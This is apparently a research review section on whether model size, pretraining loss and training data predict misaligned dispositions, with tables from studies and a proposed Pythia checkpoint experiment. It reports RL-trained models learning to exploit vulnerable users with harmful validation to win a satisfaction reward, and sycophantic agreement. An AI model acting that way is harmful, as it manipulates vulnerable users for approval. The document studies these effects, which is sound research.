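In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found that the effect of scale can depend on the setting as well as the behavior. They used reinforcement learning to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings. In Therapy Talk, the model acts as a therapist for users with ongoing problems such as substance abuse. In Action Advice, a general assistant advises users who are considering something harmful for the first time. In the third setting, users ask political questions.

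The reward was a second language model's prediction of how satisfied each user would be with an answer. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they preferred harmful validation or, in the political setting, agreement with their own ideology. A third model scored how far each answer exploited this preference. The researchers measured how much higher these scores were for gameable users than for the others, and recorded the largest gap during training. The table gives the rank correlation of this largest gap with parameter count and with Ren and colleagues' capability score.

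| Setting | Correlation with parameter count | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| Action Advice | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Political questions | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Larger models exploited users less in Therapy Talk and more in the other two settings. The models that exploited users most in Action Advice were mostly the ones that exploited them least in Therapy Talk. Each model has the same loss in all three settings, so plotting exploitation against loss instead of size can't remove this reversal.

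To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Presenting the assistant as a therapist alone removed the positive correlation with model size. To approach the strong negative correlation of Therapy Talk, they also had to state the users' vulnerability explicitly and remove differences in how the two kinds of user wrote. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but also detect and exploit subtler signs that a user wants approval.

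This result fits the formula that separates a model's ability to perform a behavior from its tendency to do so. Here, the tendency depends on the setting. A researcher might conclude that lower loss makes models safer after testing only Therapy Talk, or less safe after testing only Action Advice.

Eshuijs and colleagues also trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B in Therapy Talk. Both learned to exploit gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while their chat versions did so little or not at all. Each base model had the same size and pretraining as its chat version, so neither parameter count nor pretraining loss could have predicted the difference. The researchers attribute it to safety training, which makes harmful answers so rare that reinforcement learning has few to reward.

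Testing the chat models before reinforcement learning wouldn't have predicted the outcome either. Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no gap in Therapy Talk, but after training the 4-billion-parameter model exploited users more than the two smallest models in the family did. With only 11 models, one family's unusual training could change the correlations considerably. But the direction of the size effect in Therapy Talk stayed the same whichever single model the researchers left out.

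### Changing the data at a fixed size

Tice and colleagues trained models on different text about AI. The models were all the same size and saw about 550 billion tokens each, so their training compute was nearly the same. The researchers then gave them scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned choice. One set of scenarios came from articles and similar sources, and some models' training data included synthetic documents about comparable situations. The researchers added no such documents for a second set, which came from textbooks.

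| Change to the pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

These differences are large for models with almost the same parameter count and compute. The improvement on textbook questions suggests that the models learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. The harmful documents had a narrower effect, raising misalignment only on the kind of question they covered.

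After identical post-training, the unmodified model averaged 0.49 across seven benchmarks of general ability, the model without most AI discussion 0.48, and the one with added documents about aligned AI 0.45. The last model did much worse on two tests, falling from 0.85 to 0.74 on ARC-Easy and from 0.66 to 0.55 on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. The model without most AI discussion is therefore the better match for the unmodified one in ability, but it made misaligned choices 14 percentage points less often on the article questions.

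The main comparison uses benchmarks and doesn't establish that the models had equal pretraining loss, though the added documents were probably too few to change it much. The team released its models, so anyone could check this by measuring their losses on the same held-out text. But there was only one training run for each kind of data, so it would still be unclear how much of a modest difference in behavior came from random variation. Random variation is a much less plausible explanation for the fall from 45% to 9%.

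Post-training preserved some of these differences and changed others. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the unmodified assistant made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the assistant whose pretraining included documents about aligned AI. But the assistant whose pretraining included documents about misaligned AI also did better than the unmodified one, even though its base model had done worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to remove. Ranking base models by their tendencies can therefore give the wrong order for the finished assistants, even when all receive the same post-training.

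The timing of the added text had a fairly small effect. The researchers trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from documents about aligned AI. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had received such documents throughout pretraining. A short addition like this could produce pairs of models that differ in disposition but share almost all of their training. Researchers would still need to compare the models' abilities, because the extra training lowered the post-trained model's MMLU score from 0.53 to 0.47.

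Korbak and others (2023) had already built human preferences into pretraining, and McKenzie and colleagues cite their work as a possible way to reduce inverse scaling. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in a small model trained on artificial sequences. They first taught the model "aligned" answers and then fine-tuned it on "misaligned" answers to one type of problem. When more of its pretraining examples had been misaligned, fine-tuning on a hard task spread the misaligned answers to more kinds of problem. This study also kept the model's size fixed, and sequences without meaning are weak evidence about harmful behavior in assistants.

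### An equal-loss experiment with existing checkpoints

None of these experiments measures an alignment property while varying model size at a fixed loss. Marek and colleagues matched models of different sizes by loss, but studied forgetting. The public Pythia checkpoints would allow a similar experiment on dispositions without new pretraining, because all eight models were trained on the same text in the same order and their developers saved a copy every 2 billion tokens.

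A researcher would first measure each checkpoint's loss on held-out text from the Pile. The models share a tokenizer, so loss per token would be enough to compare them. The researcher would then choose several losses that models of different sizes reach and, for each size, find the checkpoint nearest to each loss. The table uses the Chinchilla formula to estimate where in training larger models would match the loss of the finished 1.4-billion-parameter model, but the actual matches would depend on the measured losses.

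| Parameters | Tokens, published constants | Tokens, re-fit constants | Compute (6ND), published constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 300 billion | 300 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| 2.8 billion | 130 billion | 96 billion | 2.2 × 10²¹ |
| 6.9 billion | 66 billion | 44 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ |
| 12 billion | 50 billion | 32 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ |

In this group, size varies by a factor of 8.6 while loss stays the same. If the larger models repeat misconceptions or agree with users more often, size or some other difference between the runs affects the behavior beyond its effect on loss. But compute varies by a factor of only about 1.6, so the comparison can't show whether loss is a better measure than compute. To test that, the researcher would need models from more and less efficient training recipes, and would have to account for the effects of different training data.

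Truthfulness could be the first behavior to test. Michaelov and Bergen have already published scores for 64 Pythia checkpoints, and their whole evaluation took less than 42 hours on one graphics processor. Someone could measure the same checkpoints' losses and use them in the regression test for sufficiency.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so chance could separate two equally accurate models by up to about 5 points. A single matched pair would therefore miss a small effect of model size. Comparing models of several sizes at several losses would give a more precise estimate, if the analysis accounted for the correlation between checkpoints from the same run.

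Sycophancy needs a more careful test, because a small model may not understand the user's opinion well enough to follow it. Canale suggests asking the same question with no opinion, with the user's opinion, and with the opposite opinion. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the opinion or failed to recognize it. Asking the model separately what the user believes would help distinguish these cases. Weak models also handle lettered options badly, so comparing the probabilities they assign to full answers would be better.

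The larger models in each matched group would be unfinished checkpoints, so the researcher should keep training them while lowering the learning rate until the loss settles, and then match the losses again. The researcher could use the repeated Pythia runs in *PolyPythias* to check whether behavior differs more between sizes at equal loss than between random seeds. If it doesn't, the results would be no reason to attribute the difference in behavior to size.

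To learn about assistants, the researcher could give every matched checkpoint the same instruction tuning and repeat the tests. If the checkpoints differed only after tuning, pretraining loss would be an adequate measure of the base models' behavior but not of how they respond to further training. The models released by Tice and colleagues would allow the reverse comparison, with size fixed and only the text about AI changed. If their losses are nearly equal, the gap between 45% and 31% misaligned choices would directly show that models with the same size and nearly the same loss can have different dispositions.
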